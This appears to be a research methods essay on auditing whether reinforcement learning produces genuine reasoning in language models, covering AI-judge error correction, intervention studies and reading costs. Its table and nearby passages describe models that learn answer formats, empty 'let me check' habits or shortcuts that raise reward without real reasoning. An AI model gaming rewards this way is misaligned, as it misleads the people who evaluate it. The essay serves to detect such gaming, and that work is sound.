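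The corrected rate clearly rose with training, by 12.3 points with a standard error of about 1.8, but the ratio between the two rates is uncertain. The rate after training, 15.6%, could be anywhere from about two to six times the base model's rate, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the other figures. The best way to narrow this range is to read more unflagged traces from the base model. If another 400 contained rechecks at the same rate, the standard error of the base model's corrected rate would fall from 1.0 to about 0.55 points. People are tempted to skip this reading because nearly all of these traces contain nothing of interest.

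Even this mediocre judge saves some reading. Without it, reading 200 randomly drawn traces from the base model would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and matching the 1.0 points above would take about 330 traces.

The correction is a special case of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many machine-made labels with a few reliable ones:

estimate = average of the judge's labels on all traces + average of (human label − judge's label) on the traces people read

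Before training, this gives 8% minus 4.7 points, which is the same 3.3%. The traces people read must be a random sample, or weighted to represent one, as they are here. The method also works for other quantities, such as the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a behaviour. As long as the human labels are right, a bad judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labels correct the judge's errors on average.

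### From a rate to an explanation

The team can compare corrected rates for the base and trained models on the same problems to tell whether the behaviour is new, more common or unchanged. The next step is to relate the behaviour to accuracy, comparing attempts at the same problem so that hard problems don't distort the result.

Errors in the labels can also distort this comparison. Suppose a genuine recheck raises the chance of a right answer by 20 points, both before and after training. Before training, 30% of the flagged traces and 1% of the unflagged ones contain a genuine recheck, so the flagged traces will be more accurate by 20 × (0.30 − 0.01), or 5.8 points. After training, those shares are 70% and 2%, so the gap will be 20 × (0.70 − 0.02), or 13.6 points. Rechecking would seem to have become more than twice as useful, although only the reliability of the labels changed.

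It also helps if the judge labels shifts without considering whether the answer was right. Under D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's rubric, GPT-4o assessed together whether the trace was correct, whether it contained a shift, and whether the shift helped. A judge that has just marked an answer wrong may label a change of approach differently than if it had marked the answer right, which could create a false link between shifts and errors or hide a real one.

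Even a clean comparison within each problem can't separate a cause from a symptom, so the team also has to intervene. It can block reflective words, cut traces short, plant errors, or change the model before reinforcement learning begins. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a small number of Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display particular behaviours. After fine-tuning on traces that displayed all four behaviours, Llama learned about as well as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Traces with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well. Empty traces, or traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama's score at about 30–35%.

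These results are good evidence that what a model writes before reinforcement learning affects how much it gains. They are weaker evidence for the four behaviours, because the control traces contained no reasoning. Ordinary solutions without checking or backtracking would have been a better control. In a further experiment that came closer to this, the researchers used Qwen2.5-32B to sort mathematical web documents by whether they showed the behaviours, rewrote both groups in the same format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Only the model trained on documents with the behaviours caught up with Qwen. Any sorting mistakes would have made the two groups more alike, which if anything makes the result more impressive.

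During reinforcement learning, the primed Llama used backtracking and verification more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. Kou and colleagues taught a different model to open sentences with "Wait", but it stopped doing so during reinforcement learning. The two experiments also used different tasks, but a plausible explanation is that backtracking helped the Llama solve Countdown puzzles, while adding "Wait" didn't help the other model.

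An intervention should be tested on cases where it could do harm as well as cases where it could help. Guo and colleagues stopped two models when each had detected a conflict between its current answer and the evidence, deleted the earlier reasoning, and let the model continue from the picture and a summary of the conflict. In 60 cases where its current answer was wrong, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept that answer 34 times with its reasoning intact and 15 times after the deletion. But the number of right answers rose only from 6 to 11, so it usually replaced one wrong answer with another. In 22 cases where its current answer was right, the deletion raised the number of errors from 1 to 4.

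Finally, the team should reread cases where its measures disagree. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after a correct step and measured how often OLMo-3 revised the step. According to the AI judge, the final checkpoint revised it 15.3 points more often after "Wait," than after "Next," but a simple program that looked for changed values found no difference. The program detected a changed value in only 28 of the 349 revisions the judge found.

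Closer checks showed that neither the program nor the AI judge could be trusted. Another language model reviewed 50 passages in which the program had detected a changed value and confirmed only 5 of them. In 40 passages that people labelled, the judge had caught only 27% of the revisions. The researchers considered the experiment inconclusive. A fixed rule is more predictable than an AI judge, but it needs just as much checking.

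### When traces and scores agree or disagree

After these steps, a team knows whether the traces are convincing, meaning that blind readers find real checks and corrections in them, and whether scores have risen. There are four combinations:

| Traces | Scores | What this suggests | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Rising | The model may have learned a useful way of reasoning, or the two may have improved separately | Block the behaviour and see whether accuracy falls; compare with the base model |
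| Convincing | Flat | The reflection is decorative, its gains and losses cancel, or the benchmark is too easy or too hard | Count answers that go from wrong to right and from right to wrong; use problems of other difficulties |
| Unconvincing | Rising | The model learned the format, recalled answers or found a shortcut, or it does the useful work without writing it down | Use new problems and several scoring rules; make the model answer without a trace |
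| Unconvincing | Flat | There is no evidence that reasoning emerged | Check that the training worked and that the sample could have revealed a change |

DeepSeek reported convincing traces together with rising scores. People find this combination the most persuasive, and it is also when they are most likely to stop investigating too soon. A model that learns to put its answer in the right tags and picks up a habit of writing "let me check" will show both, even if every check is useless. The planted-error test is a good next step because it needs only the base model, the trained model and some partial solutions.

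If the traces are convincing but the scores are flat, the model may be finding better answers and then dropping them. Guo and colleagues found this often. Doubao 2.1 Pro, a model from ByteDance, reached a better interpretation of a puzzle 1,084 times during its substantive revisions and failed to keep it 653 times. Someone who read only its final answers would have missed those discoveries, and someone who read only the discoveries would have overestimated how well it solved puzzles. In a training run, a growing number of such discoveries with no change in the score would suggest that the model was getting better at finding good answers but not yet at choosing them.

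In zero-RL, scores often rise even though the traces are unconvincing. Qwen3-8B, trained to compare research ideas, gave verdicts in nine tokens and still received about as much reward as before. Such a gain can still be useful to a team that wants a better forecaster and doesn't care how the model reaches its verdict, but the team shouldn't call it emergent reasoning based on the score alone.

If neither the outputs nor the scores have changed, most likely nothing of interest happened. Before concluding this, the team should check the reward during training and its sample sizes. Giving partial credit may also reveal progress on problems that the model never quite finishes.

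### Search tools, costs and objections

Docent, from the research laboratory Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with logs from the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, make it much easier to label transcripts in bulk. Researchers describe a behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model searches a large collection of transcripts for it. These tools are useful for a first reading and for finding odd cases. But an AI judge produces the match counts, so people need to check them as they would any other AI judge's results.

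That check takes the most time. Reading 200 traces at each of nine checkpoints means 1,800 readings. At three minutes each, they take 90 hours for one reader, or 180 hours in total if two people read every trace, and traces of several thousand words take much longer than three minutes. A team can save time by checking only the base model, one middle checkpoint and the last one, if it makes no claims about the trend between them. It can also label sentences instead of whole traces, as the panel did for OLMo-3, but some revisions are hard to recognise without the lines before them. Even so, a few weeks of reading would have added relatively little to the cost of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

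A more fundamental objection is that a codebook written for human habits might not fit a new way of reasoning produced by reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive and suggest adding analogies and a model's awareness of what it knows. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) treats the four behaviours as a human-defined baseline and compares its own method of describing reasoning with them. Any fixed list will have gaps, so the first reading should come before the codebook. The unflagged traces that people read to correct the judge's rate can also reveal new behaviours, as long as readers can note anything unusual instead of only answering yes or no. If they find something new, the team should add it to the codebook and relabel every checkpoint, including the base model. Otherwise the new category will be labelled only in later checkpoints and will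 seem to have emerged during training.

Judges may also share the biases of the models they label. A judge may more readily accept reasoning in a style close to its own, and most judges have learned from much the same web text as the models they assess. *AhaPro* compared Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5 as annotators, and both were also among the eleven models under evaluation. The two annotators agreed on whether a trace contained a substantive event in 89.7% of 50 traces, but the F1 for matching individual events was only 76.7%. Even when two AI judges agree, both may be making the same mistake.

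Using a second judge from another model family helps. In the OLMo-3 audit, the disagreement between Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b would have been a warning even without the human labels, though it would not have shown which model was right. People have biases too, and they may defer to a machine's suggestion. In an earlier version of that audit, an AI agent drafted the labels, and the panel checked and confirmed every one. Kou and colleagues later ran the 60-sentence audit without suggestions, which is slower but provides an independent standard for checking the model judges.
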